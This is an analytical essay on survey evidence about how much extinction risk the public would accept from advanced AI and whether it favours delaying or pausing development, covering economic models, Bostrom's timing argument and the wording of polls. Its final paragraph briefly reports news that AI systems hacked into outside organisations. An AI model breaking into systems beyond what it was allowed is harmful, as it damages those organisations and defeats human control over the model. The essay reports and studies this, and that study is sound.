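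They may have been weighing things that the model does not include. Jones acknowledges that it treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population, and that many people would find extinction worse. A commenter in *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth*, a LessWrong discussion, goes further, arguing that the model leaves out the real arguments against extinction and so greatly overvalues options that risk it. The model does count the welfare of future generations, but it places no separate value on humanity's achievements. Participants in Coleman and colleagues' study named the loss of all human progress as one of the strongest reasons extinction would be bad.

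Growiec and Prettner reach a much lower limit. In their main case, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, future welfare counts for 3% less each year, and curvature is 1.5, a value they consider realistic. They find that society should accept no more than a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. The limit rises to 45% with a curvature of 1 and falls to about 1 in 87,000 with a curvature of 2.

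Much of the gap between these results and Jones's comes from different assumptions about the value of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to survive, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum, as if someone who spends $47,000 a year could live on one dollar a year. At a curvature of 1.5, this assumption makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. With Jones's value of life and their other assumptions unchanged, their limit would have been about 16% instead of 0.28%. The 0.28% limit is therefore weak support for the people who refused SARA's 1%.

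Their estimates of willingness to pay are less sensitive to this assumption. With a curvature of 1, they find that society should give up 87.5% of its consumption forever to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Using Jones's value of life would lower this only to about 80%. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds. Consumption in this scenario grows by 30% a year, so giving up 87.5% of it would leave people about as rich as they would otherwise have been seven years earlier.

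The same society would accept a 45% chance of extinction if it had no other way to get AI. So a high maximum acceptable risk doesn't imply a low willingness to pay for safety. Someone who accepts SARA's 1% risk could still want governments to spend heavily on reducing it.

### Why people might refuse a 1% risk

Some of the people who turned down SARA's offer may have had a considered limit below 1%, and would accept the same benefits at a risk of, say, 1 in 10,000. Others may refuse to trade any chance of a catastrophe for any benefit, as some doctors do with cancer. They would have given the same answer if the risk had been one in a million.

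Others may have doubted the benefits. In Jones's model, 20 more years of life justify a risk of about 8.5% if people are certain to get them as long as AI doesn't kill everyone. A person who thinks she has only a one in ten chance of getting them would accept at most about 0.9%, so she could refuse a 1% risk without being unusually cautious. Respondents may also have thought the risk was higher than 1%. Few trusted technology companies to keep AI safe, and someone who suspects the true risk is 5% may answer with that number in mind.

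A follow-up question could distinguish these explanations: "Suppose AI were certain to bring these benefits unless it caused a catastrophe. What is the highest chance of catastrophe you would accept?" The answers should run from 10% down to one in a million and include "none, however small". People who had refused 1% only because they doubted the benefits would now accept 1% or more. Those who had thought about their limit and set it below 1% would choose a smaller number, and those who refuse to trade any chance of catastrophe for benefits would choose "none".

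Some people would still misjudge very small probabilities or fail to imagine that the benefits were certain. Researchers could check the answers by reversing the question, as the FDA's obesity tool does, and asking how large the benefits must be to justify a 1% risk. A person with a considered limit should be able to name a benefit, such as 50 extra years of life, while a person who refuses to trade risk for benefits would say that nothing is enough.

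## Willingness to wait for a safer technology

Someone who refuses a 1% chance of catastrophe may still want advanced AI if researchers can make it safer first. In SARA, 80% backed a ten-year delay to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%. Noetel reports that a majority also supported a fifty-year delay, but he doesn't give the exact figure, so support may have fallen by almost 30 points or hardly at all. He also doesn't give results for delays between ten and fifty years or say whether the fifty-year delay came with the same cut in risk.

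If it did, everyone who supported it would wait at least 11 years for each percentage point of risk removed, five times the minimum implied by support for a ten-year delay. Most Australian adults will be dead in fifty years, so many supporters of the longer delay were giving up advanced AI for themselves, either for the sake of later generations or because they didn't expect to miss it. Respondents who assumed they could keep today's chatbots may have thought they were giving up very little.

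Fewer Australians support slowing AI development when they aren't told that a slowdown would make it safer. In a 2026 Resolve poll that included no risk figures, 31% thought AI development should slow down and 10% wanted a pause, according to VOV's *Người dân Australia gia tăng lo ngại về AI*.

### What respondents had to assume

To answer the ten-year question as asked, a respondent had to believe that the delay would work. Cutting the risk from 5% to 0.5% in ten years would require safety research to remove about 21% of the remaining risk every year, and nobody knows whether it could. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a paper about AI far more capable than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects researchers to learn fastest in the weeks and months after they have a dangerous system to test, and more slowly before that. If he is right, waiting ten years before such a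 system exists would reduce the risk less than waiting ten years afterwards.

She also had to accept the risk figures, which many Australians would dispute. *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (Roy Morgan, 2025) reports that only 25% believed AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next twenty years. A 5% risk of extinction would seem far too high to most of the others. But *Australians are concerned about AI risks* reports that about a third of respondents to the 2024 round of SARA thought it at least "moderately likely" that AI would cause human extinction within fifty years, and 5% may have seemed too low to them.

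The question also makes sense only if everyone waits. Bostrom says it is unclear which AI developer is ahead, and that any lead is a matter of months. If one company or country paused alone for ten years, someone else would probably build the technology. If the rival's AI carried the same 5% risk, the delay would achieve nothing, but little would be lost, because the rival's AI would bring the same medicines. The delay can do harm if the rival is more reckless. If the rival's system carries a 10% risk, and there is a 47% chance that the rival goes ahead, the average risk is about 5%, the same as without the delay.

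*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a model of competing countries to argue that self-interest could lead governments to a moratorium on superintelligence. But Bostrom lists many ways that even an agreed pause could go wrong. Work could move into secret or military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. A temporary pause could also become permanent, and a government strong enough to enforce it worldwide might itself be dangerous. He gives no probabilities for these outcomes, so they are reasons to doubt the promised 0.5% but don't show how far off it might be.

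### How many lives a delay could cost

SARA's question, as Noetel describes it, didn't mention people who would die during the delay and whom advanced AI might have saved. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 600 million in ten years. If "catastrophe" means that everyone dies, the cut in risk is worth about 360 million lives on average. A ten-year delay therefore costs more lives than it saves only if AI would have prevented more than

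360 million ÷ 600 million = 60%

of the deaths in that period. The table repeats the calculation for smaller catastrophes and for a fifty-year delay, assuming the same cut in risk and 60 million deaths a year throughout.

| A catastrophe kills | Expected lives saved by the cut in risk | Share of deaths AI must prevent for ten years' delay to cost more | Share for fifty years' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
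| Everyone | 360 million | 60% | 12% |
| One person in ten | 36 million | 6% | 1.2% |
| One million people | 45,000 | 0.0075% | 0.0015% |

The smallest of these is plausible, since Saeri and colleagues counted more than a million deaths as a catastrophe. If SARA's respondents had the same threshold in mind, a ten-year delay would lose more lives than it saved if AI prevented just one death in 13,000, which it could do by making roads safer. If they were thinking of extinction, AI would have to prevent a much larger share of deaths. Cancer causes roughly a sixth of all deaths, so even if AI cured it completely on the first day, a ten-year delay would still save more lives than it lost, though a fifty-year delay would not.

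New medicines take years to test and distribute, but delaying AI would still delay any cures it produces. If AI would have produced a cancer cure in 15 years, a ten-year delay would mean the cure arrives in 25, and patients it could have saved would die in the meantime.

Counting lives treats the death of a child in a catastrophe as equal to the death of a 90-year-old in hospital. Bostrom estimates that the average person alive today has about 40 years left. If everyone whom AI saved from an ordinary death gained ten more years, preventing all 600 million deaths would add 6 billion years of life. The 360 million people saved by the cut in risk would keep 14.4 billion years, more than twice as many. Counted this way, a ten-year delay is worthwhile however many of the 600 million deaths AI could prevent, but the answer would be completely different if AI could stop people ageing.

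### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. The surgery may kill the patient immediately, but without it the disease will kill him before long. It may be best to wait for a more skilful surgeon, but not so long that the patient dies first. Bostrom thinks this comparison is better than the common one to Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, whereas everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine.

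The argument counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would give everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for good. That rate is about 0.07%, which works out at an average of 1,400 more years of life. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching increases life expectancy when

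(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

so any risk below 97% is worth taking.

The choice SARA offered was about timing. In Bostrom's model of that choice, safety research steadily reduces the risk from AI while people go on dying of other causes. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it removes more danger than it adds. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

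where m₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying before superintelligence, m₁ is the chance afterwards, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5%. At SARA's rate of progress r is about 0.23, and the formula gives 9.5%. SARA's starting risk of 5% is already below that, so people should launch immediately. Launching now gives an average of 1,330 more years of life, and launching in ten years gives 1,094.

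But 2.5% is much too high for the near future. Bostrom chose it because a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year gives people an average of 40 more years of life. Real death rates start low and climb steeply in old age. At 2.5%, 200 million people would die each year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.78% of the population. The table shows the best delay under each rate, assuming SARA's pace of safety progress and a constant death rate until launch.

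| Risk if launched today | Best delay at Bostrom's death rate | Best delay at the actual death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | About 2 years |
| 20% | About 3 years | About 8 years |
| 50% | About 7 years | About 12 years |

With the actual rate, launching now still beats waiting ten years, but by much less (1,330 years of life against about 1,298). Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3% a year, which makes distant centuries count for little. With both changes, the advantage of launching now over waiting ten years shrinks to about 1%, though it rises to about 15% if life after superintelligence is twice as good as life today. He also has a version for people who dislike risking their lives, which favours somewhat longer delays. His approach therefore gives good reason to doubt a fifty-year delay, but whether ten years is too long at a starting risk of 5% depends on assumptions about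 which reasonable people could disagree.

Bostrom recommends building the technology quickly, then pausing for a few months or years, when safety work is most productive, before deploying it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In one version of his model, developers test the finished system repeatedly, launching sooner if it passes and later if it fails. This is more sensible than choosing a launch date in advance, provided that someone who can stop the launch acts on the results.

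### Who gains from waiting

The best delay for a person depends on their age. An Australian aged 30 has less than a 1% chance of dying in the next ten years. If waiting cuts her risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by 4.5 percentage points, she is safer waiting, even if AI would make her immune to disease. About half of Australians aged 80 will die within ten years, so on the same assumptions an 80-year-old should want to launch at once. For someone in their fifties, the chance of dying within ten years is about equal to the reduction in catastrophe risk.

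Bostrom says that sick and poor people also have less to lose and more to gain. This is a reason for society to move faster under prioritarian ethics, which gives extra weight to the worst off.

If people reason this way, support for delay should fall with age, which surveys could test. The evidence on attitudes to AI suggests the opposite, since Roy Morgan found older Australians more sceptical of it. Bostrom anticipates that people's stated views may not follow their self-interest. Older people may care more about their grandchildren than about their own chance of being cured, and people of different ages may disagree about how dangerous AI is or what it could do for them. Some may not want to live for centuries.

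### Objections to counting only years of life

Many of the replies to Bostrom dispute his premises more than his calculations. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objects that besides years of healthy life, people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand. He also says that Bostrom's surgery comparison lets a social planner choose the date of the operation without asking the patient. Bostrom replies that concern for relatives can favor either speed or delay, since people have parents who are close to death as well as children who could wait.

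That answers only part of the objection, because Bostrom's calculation puts no separate value on humanity's survival. The arithmetic behind the 97% limit also implies that a technology certain to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years would be about as good as doing nothing, which hardly anyone would accept.

In the same discussion, Bostrom says he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it is worth working out what follows from one part of a more complicated morality. According to the preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, other important factors would affect the best date. In 2003, Bostrom argued that even very long delays can be justified if they make extinction less likely and the lives of future generations count.

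A simple calculation shows how far future generations change the answer. Suppose that all that matters is whether humanity survives, and that a safe superintelligence would remove every other threat to it. Launching now gives a 95% chance of survival. Launching in ten years gives 99.5%, multiplied by the chance that nothing else destroys humanity first. Waiting is better unless that other danger exceeds

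1 − (0.95 ÷ 0.995) ≈ 4.5%

over the ten years. The Americans surveyed by Coleman and colleagues gave a median of only 5% for extinction from any cause over the rest of the century. On their figures, a ten-year delay is clearly worthwhile, and a much longer one could be too. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was nevertheless surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks than that.

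Participants in the LessWrong discussion disagreed about whether the public cares about humanity's future. One pointed to falling birth rates and weak climate policy as evidence that people care mainly about those already alive. Another answered that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste, which would be strange if voters didn't care what happens after they die. The majority support for a fifty-year delay in SARA fits the second view better, but people might also favor a delay because they expect nothing good from AI.

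Bostrom's comparison also leaves out outcomes worse than death. One commenter worries that the people who control a superintelligence could use it to dominate everyone else permanently. Even a small chance of this would strengthen the case for waiting, because a launch that kills nobody could still be a disaster. Others object that superintelligence soon and dying of old age are not the only options, since governments could pay for research on ageing directly. Bostrom agrees that better medicine would justify a longer wait, but says progress has been slow. If scientists found a way to cut deaths from ageing by 90% within five years, he says, a fifty-year delay could make sense, because most people alive today would live to see the end of it.

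Some critics give the numbers little weight because they think the danger is large and close. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, a 58-year-old Swedish mathematician, wonders whether AI will kill him before he reaches 65. He calls the push for faster AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. By SARA's figures, someone his age would gain about as much as he lost from a ten-year delay, so his objection depends on either thinking those figures are too low or caring about more than his own survival.

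### The cost of waiting for safer cars

Researchers could use real data to estimate how waiting for safer self-driving cars would affect road deaths, because the number of people killed by cars is already known. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the American research organisation RAND, compared letting companies sell driverless cars as soon as they were 10% safer than the average human driver with making them wait until the cars were 75% or 90% safer. Kalra and Groves then estimated road deaths under many combinations of assumptions about how the technology might develop.

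In the long term, waiting led to at best a similar number of deaths and at worst over half a million more. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes the report as finding that, in the short term, early release saved more lives in "nearly all" conditions.

Most of the half a million lives saved must come from cars that improve a great deal after they go on sale and reach more drivers sooner because companies released them early. About 35,000 people died on American roads in 2015, so cutting deaths by a tenth would save only 3,500 a year, or 105,000 over thirty years, even if every car in the country were driverless. Regulators can therefore learn little from the result about a technology that stays only 10% better.

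There was also no way to be sure in advance that a self-driving car was safe. Proving it through road tests would take decades or longer, according to *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017), RAND's announcement of the report. Someone who demanded proof before release could wait that long while people kept dying in ordinary car crashes.

The public seems to prefer the policy that Kalra and Groves warned against. The Chinese and South Korean respondents who wanted driverless cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers were asking for 75% to 80% fewer deaths, which is about what the stricter policy requires. They weren't asked to weigh this against the deaths of people in ordinary cars while they waited, so they may not have considered those deaths. SARA's respondents weren't asked about the downsides of waiting either, and may also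 have overlooked them.

In Kalra and Groves' study, releasing self-driving cars early saves lives because the cars can improve after they are in use. That reasoning doesn't apply to an AI system whose first serious failure could kill everyone.

### Why people wanted faster vaccine trials

During the Covid-19 pandemic, most people chose speed over caution. In *Broad cross-national public support for accelerated COVID-19 vaccine trial designs*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2020) surveyed 5,920 people in Australia, Canada, Hong Kong, New Zealand, Singapore, South Africa, Britain and the United States in May 2020, when no vaccine existed. They asked about two trial designs that could produce one sooner. In a challenge trial, scientists vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them, instead of waiting for enough of them to catch the virus in daily life. In an integrated trial, scientists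 combine the usual mid-stage test of safety and immune response with the large final test of whether the vaccine works.

Challenge trials and integrated trials could both save time but exposed volunteers to more risk. Broockman and colleagues found that 75% of respondents preferred challenge trials to traditional ones, and 63% preferred integrated trials. Support was similar across countries and social groups. Respondents had read about the differences between the designs, and most answered questions about them correctly, so confusion is unlikely to explain the result.

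However, the survey can't show that people would accept a less safe *vaccine*, because scientists would still have tested it before giving it to the public. The extra danger fell on a limited number of volunteers who had agreed to take the risk, while everyone else stood to get the vaccine sooner. With AI, the danger would fall on everyone. Someone who thinks people should choose their own risks could therefore consistently support speeding up the vaccine and delaying AI.

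The harm from waiting was also far more obvious in 2020. Thousands of people were dying of Covid-19 every day, and respondents were living with closed schools and travel restrictions. A vaccine had a clear purpose and would let them return to normal life. The patients whom advanced AI might save are dying of familiar diseases, and no one can say which of those diseases it would cure. Researchers could test how much this matters by repeating SARA's question and telling a random half of respondents how many people die in ten years and what share of those deaths AI might prevent. If support for delay were much lower in that half, part of the 80% would come from people who hadn't thought about the deaths that waiting might allow.

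Trust may matter too. Scientists need approval from ethics committees before they infect a volunteer, and they have run challenge trials for other diseases for decades. Few Australians trust technology companies in that way, so a person who would let scientists take a risk to save time might not let those companies take the same risk.

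## What polls on slowing AI find, and how the wording moves the answer

Most polls on slowing AI don't give respondents the risk figures that SARA did, and their results can look contradictory. In a June 2026 survey of American voters, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it, but only 21% chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI when the alternative was a set of safety rules.

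News reports often treat four questions as one: whether AI is developing too fast, whether it should slow down, whether developers should pause, and whether governments should ban more powerful systems until someone proves them safe. A teacher may think AI is moving too fast for her school but want help for schools rather than any change to AI itself. Her colleague may want slower progress but think a complete pause would do more harm than good.

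### Four questions about pace

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Another 27% said the pace was "about right", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. The question measures dissatisfaction with the pace, but respondents didn't have to choose a remedy or consider what they would lose if progress slowed.

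CBS News and YouGov polled Americans on 16–18 September and found that they wanted to slow AI development but not stop it (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*).

That same week, Politico published a poll on pausing AI development. The research firm Public First had surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain) on 13–15 September. According to the Romanian news channel Digi24, respondents could say that AI is already good enough and its development should pause to reduce risks, or that development should continue for "significant benefits". IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that between 45.1% and 50.8% chose the pause, depending on the country, and between 30.6% and 39.8% chose to continue.

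Digi24 writes that a majority of adults want a pause. To Pontiki's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026) more accurately uses the Greek term for a relative majority, meaning the largest group but not necessarily more than half. Support passed 50% only in Britain, and by less than the poll's 2.2-point margin of error. The question also combined two opinions, so a person who wanted a pause for safety but thought AI was still nowhere near good enough had no suitable answer.

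The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy and research group, surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), found that 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. The same share said superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. Only 5% wanted it developed "as quickly as possible".

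The AI Policy Institute, an American research and polling group, ran the June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording. The survey asked about a ban on "building AI systems more powerful than those currently in existence" until research proved them safe. The table compares American answers to all these questions except the CBS one.

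| Poll | Choice | For the more cautious option | For the other option | Middle option or not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Too fast or too slow | 64% | 8% | 27% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause or continue | 48% | 31% | 22% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Immediate pause until proven safe | 64% | not given | not given |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban until proven safe, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
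| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban until proven safe, or safety rules | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it: agree or disagree | 82% | 8% | 10% |

The questions also cover different technologies. AP-NORC asked about AI in general, which for many people means chatbots. The Future of Life Institute gave respondents short definitions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI before asking its questions. A person could reasonably be content with the pace of chatbot development and still want to stop development of a machine that outperforms every human expert.

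### What the pause or ban is up against

Support for a ban in the AI Policy Institute's poll was 42 points lower when the alternative was safety rules than when it was no regulation, although the description of the ban hardly changed. Because all the respondents answered both questions, at least 42% of them must have chosen the ban over no regulation but not over safety rules. Those answers can be consistent, since a voter who likes safety rules best, a ban second and no regulation least would give both.

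*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's own analysis, reaches a similar conclusion and treats the 63% mainly as a rejection of unregulated AI. The group found the same pattern with data centres. When the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, 57% of voters would have kept new ones out of their community, compared with 38% when the alternative included AI rules.

The 82% who agreed that companies should first show they can control smarter-than-human AI are harder to reconcile with the 21%, because that statement is close to a conditional ban. Some of the gap makes sense, because a system can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than people. But respondents also saw the statement without a competing policy, and it didn't mention making anything illegal.

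A pause probably loses support in the same way when people can choose a slowdown instead. About half of Politico's respondents, who weren't offered a slowdown, chose the pause. In the Australian Resolve poll, which offered both, a slowdown was about three times as popular as a pause. The polls were taken in different countries, so comparing them can't show how many people would switch. But the CBS result also suggests that some would, and this makes sense, because a person who wants AI developed more slowly will pick a pause if the only other choice is to carry on.

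*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* gave 400 American voters a fuller range of options: pause AI progress, slow it, maintain it or accelerate it. They were more likely than 120 AI researchers to choose a slower pace. But the question was what "we" should do about *risks* from advanced AI, and someone thinking only about risks has little reason to choose acceleration.

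Middle options attract many people who would otherwise have to take a side. For years, Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 37% chose "equally" in June, while 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited. A 2025 poll by Axios and Harris offered no middle option. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% preferred speed despite mistakes, leaving nobody undecided. The speed option was also harder to defend because it included mistakes.

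How pollsters treat the undecided can turn a minority into a majority. In the American part of Politico's poll, 48% chose a pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% didn't know, according to The Blaze, a conservative news site. Among people who gave an opinion, support for the pause was therefore

48 ÷ (48 + 31) ≈ 61%

Both numbers are correct. The first is better for judging how many people support a pause. The second would predict a referendum result only if undecided people abstained or voted in the same proportions as everyone else.

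In the same poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. At least 15% of Americans therefore saw such a risk and still didn't choose a pause. They may have understood "moderate" as a small chance, or doubted that a pause would work.

### Competition with China and the benefits of AI

Opponents of a slowdown often argue that China would use the time to take the lead. Politico's pollsters tested a general version of this argument by asking whether respondents' own country should accept falling behind others in AI for the sake of safety. In Britain and Canada, 53% said it should, according to Digi24. British support for a pause was 51%, so mentioning the loss of national standing doesn't seem to have deterred many people. American supporters of Donald Trump were less willing to fall behind, and almost half said the United States shouldn't, even if staying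 ahead meant taking risks. On the pause, 44% of them were in favor and 40% were against.

The AI Policy Institute asked about shared international safety standards, telling respondents that opponents feared such agreements would slow America down while China carried on without restrictions. Support was 55%, with 26% opposed. A bill requiring safety tests before release got 71% support and 13% opposition. For that question, respondents read that opponents worried about lost innovation and government control. The mention of China may explain some of the 16-point difference in support, but voters could also dislike giving foreign governments influence over American companies, which also came up in the first question.

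Many voters want both safety and a lead over China. In the institute's survey, 71% thought it more important to keep AI from America's enemies and preserve the country's strategic advantage than to give developers freedom to innovate. AP-NORC had people rate several goals separately, so they could call all of them important. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. These ratings suggest that more people would pick human control if they had to choose between the two, but AP-NORC didn't ask them to.

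There is less evidence about medical benefits. CBS News found that Americans wanted AI to slow down but were optimistic about what it could do for science. The Future of Life Institute's respondents named solving major scientific and social problems among the best reasons to develop advanced AI. Politico's question mentioned only unspecified "significant benefits". A person with a sick child might answer differently if the question named the disease. SARA named concrete benefits, but it asked about accepting a risk of catastrophe, so its results can't show how many supporters of a pause would change their minds if they knew the pause would delay a cure.

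These comparisons between questions are weaker evidence than an experiment that gives an argument to a random half of the sample, because the questions differed in their policies as well as their arguments.

### Agreement bias, question order and sponsors

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they hear, particularly if they have no firm view. Schuman and Presser demonstrated this in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). They told one random group of Americans that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60% agreed. They told another group that social conditions are more to blame, and about 57% agreed. Consistent answers would have added up to no more than 100%, so the extra 17 points came from people who would have agreed with either statement.

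The AI Policy Institute's three agree/disagree items on controlling AI got between 82% and 86% agreement, higher than any of its other policy questions. If agreement bias were as strong as in the crime experiment, about 65% would actually support waiting until companies can control smarter-than-human AI. The bias varies with the subject and the people answering, so the true figure could be higher or lower. One of the items also combined the claim that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI with the claim that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. A voter who doubted the risk but saw no harm in Congress looking into it had to accept or reject both claims together.

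Earlier questions can also affect answers to later ones. Fox News warns readers of its AI poll that wording and order can influence results. In a 1948 experiment, Hyman and Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should admit communist reporters and let them send home the news as they saw it. About 36% said yes when this question came first, compared with about 73% when it followed a question on whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters. Most people wanted access for American reporters, and after saying so, they found it harder to refuse the same access to communist reporters.

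If the published results follow the order of the questionnaire, voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey read several questions mentioning bioweapons, cyberattacks and nuclear attacks before they reached the ban. This could have made them more cautious, but there is some evidence against a large effect. Shortly before the questions about the ban, 56% said they were more concerned than excited about AI and 18% said they were more excited. Pew's figures from the same month were 52% and 9%, so the institute's voters were more excited relative to their concern. However, the two polls sampled different groups and offered different middle options, which may hide some effect of question order.

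People may also give the answers they think a researcher wants. In *Telling what they want to know* (1999), Norenzayan and Schwarz asked participants to explain why a man had committed a mass murder, using questionnaires with the letterhead of either an institute for personality research or an institute for social research. Participants who got the personality letterhead said more about the killer's character, while those who got the social research letterhead said more about his circumstances.

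Members of online panels often don't learn who is paying for a poll. Those who knew that the Future of Life Institute had commissioned a survey could guess its views, because in 2023 it organised a well-known open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. But a sponsor's choice of questions probably matters more. The AI Policy Institute, for instance, asked respondents to choose between safety rules that would prevent AI "from being used to create bioweapons" and no regulation of AI systems at all. Unsurprisingly, 78% chose the rules and 8% chose no regulation. The institute did publish every question in full and test its ban against two alternatives, so readers can see how little the 63% means by itself.

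### A choice between safety and innovation

A choice experiment avoids some of these problems, because respondents have no statement to agree with. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each participant compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, three each for AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied in three ways:

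- They aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI".
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
- The rules would apply either nationally or internationally.

Before each set of pairs, participants read a short text that gave similar space to the benefits and risks of AI in that field. The researchers randomised the order of the fields, and the order of the three features varied between participants.

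Participants chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. This understates the preference somewhat, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so the aim couldn't affect the choice. In the remaining 57% the gap was

12 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 21 points

so when people had to choose between the two aims, safety won by roughly 60% to 40%. That is a clear preference, but a far more modest one than the majorities of three or four to one in many polls.

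The gap between government and company rules was about 3 points, roughly a quarter as large. When the AI Policy Institute asked American voters who should lead on safety standards, 62% chose the government and 24% chose companies. Americans in the choice experiment also preferred government, while Brazilians slightly preferred companies, so the mix of countries explains part of the difference. The institute also gave voters a reason to choose government, namely that the risks could affect the public and national security.

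The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. Respondents in China also leaned towards safety, but the effect was too small to rule out chance. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in less developed countries may care more about the growth AI could bring. If so, results from Politico's six rich countries are an unreliable guide to world opinion on a pause.

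Favoring safety in this experiment doesn't mean wanting AI to slow down. All the proposals were forms of regulation, and participants rated even the less popular kinds above the midpoint of the scale on average. The proposals also didn't specify how much safety people would gain or how much innovation they would lose, so the results don't show how many years people would wait. None of the three fields covered a catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity, which is the danger behind most calls for a pause.

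### Who answers the poll

The science website Live Science asked its readers whether AI should be allowed to surpass human intelligence. In the 1,787 responses reported in *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'*, 46% of readers wanted to stop AI development now, 30% wanted to delay it until proper safeguards exist, and 9% thought the benefits would outweigh the risks.

With a random sample of that size, the 46% would have a margin of error of about 2.3 points, nearly the same as in Politico's poll. But the readers decided for themselves whether to take part, and those who are alarmed about AI have more reason to bother. Suppose that only 20% of all Live Science readers wanted to stop AI now, and that they were 3.4 times as likely to answer as everyone else. The result would be

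(0.20 × 3.4) ÷ (0.20 × 3.4 + 0.80) ≈ 46%

Ten times as many responses would have the same imbalance, and the website's readers also differ from the general public. The poll therefore can't show what share of the public holds each of these views. It does show that many readers hold each one, and the comments give some of their reasons, such as a belief that it is already too late.

The other polls vary in how well they deal with this problem. NORC selects households at random and invites them to join its panel. The AI Policy Institute used online panels of volunteers and adjusted the results to match the electorate by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote. That corrects for an excess of graduates, for example, but not for any difference between volunteers and other people of the same age, education and politics. Still, people don't usually join a general survey panel because of their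 opinions on AI, so these polls are much more informative than a vote under an article about AI destroying humanity.

### Whether opinion has changed

In 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that 72% already wanted to slow AI development down and 8% wanted to speed it up. AP-NORC's lower figure of 64% doesn't show that concern fell, because YouGov asked what should happen and AP-NORC asked how people judged the current pace.

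Pew's repeated question is a better guide. The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, after ChatGPT became widely known. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, including in the survey of 22–28 June 2026.

Other polls suggest that opinion of AI had begun to worsen again before the summer of 2026. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 74% of Americans thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected, but this doesn't mean they thought it was developing too fast. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI had cooled after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults.

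News then broke in July that AI systems had hacked into outside organisations. These polls don't measure its effect on opinion, because none of the pollsters asked similar samples the same question about pace before and after. By the time of the September polls, Anthropic employees had also warned that AI could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development just before Politico's survey began. Even a sharp rise in support for a pause could therefore have come more from these warnings than from the hacking.

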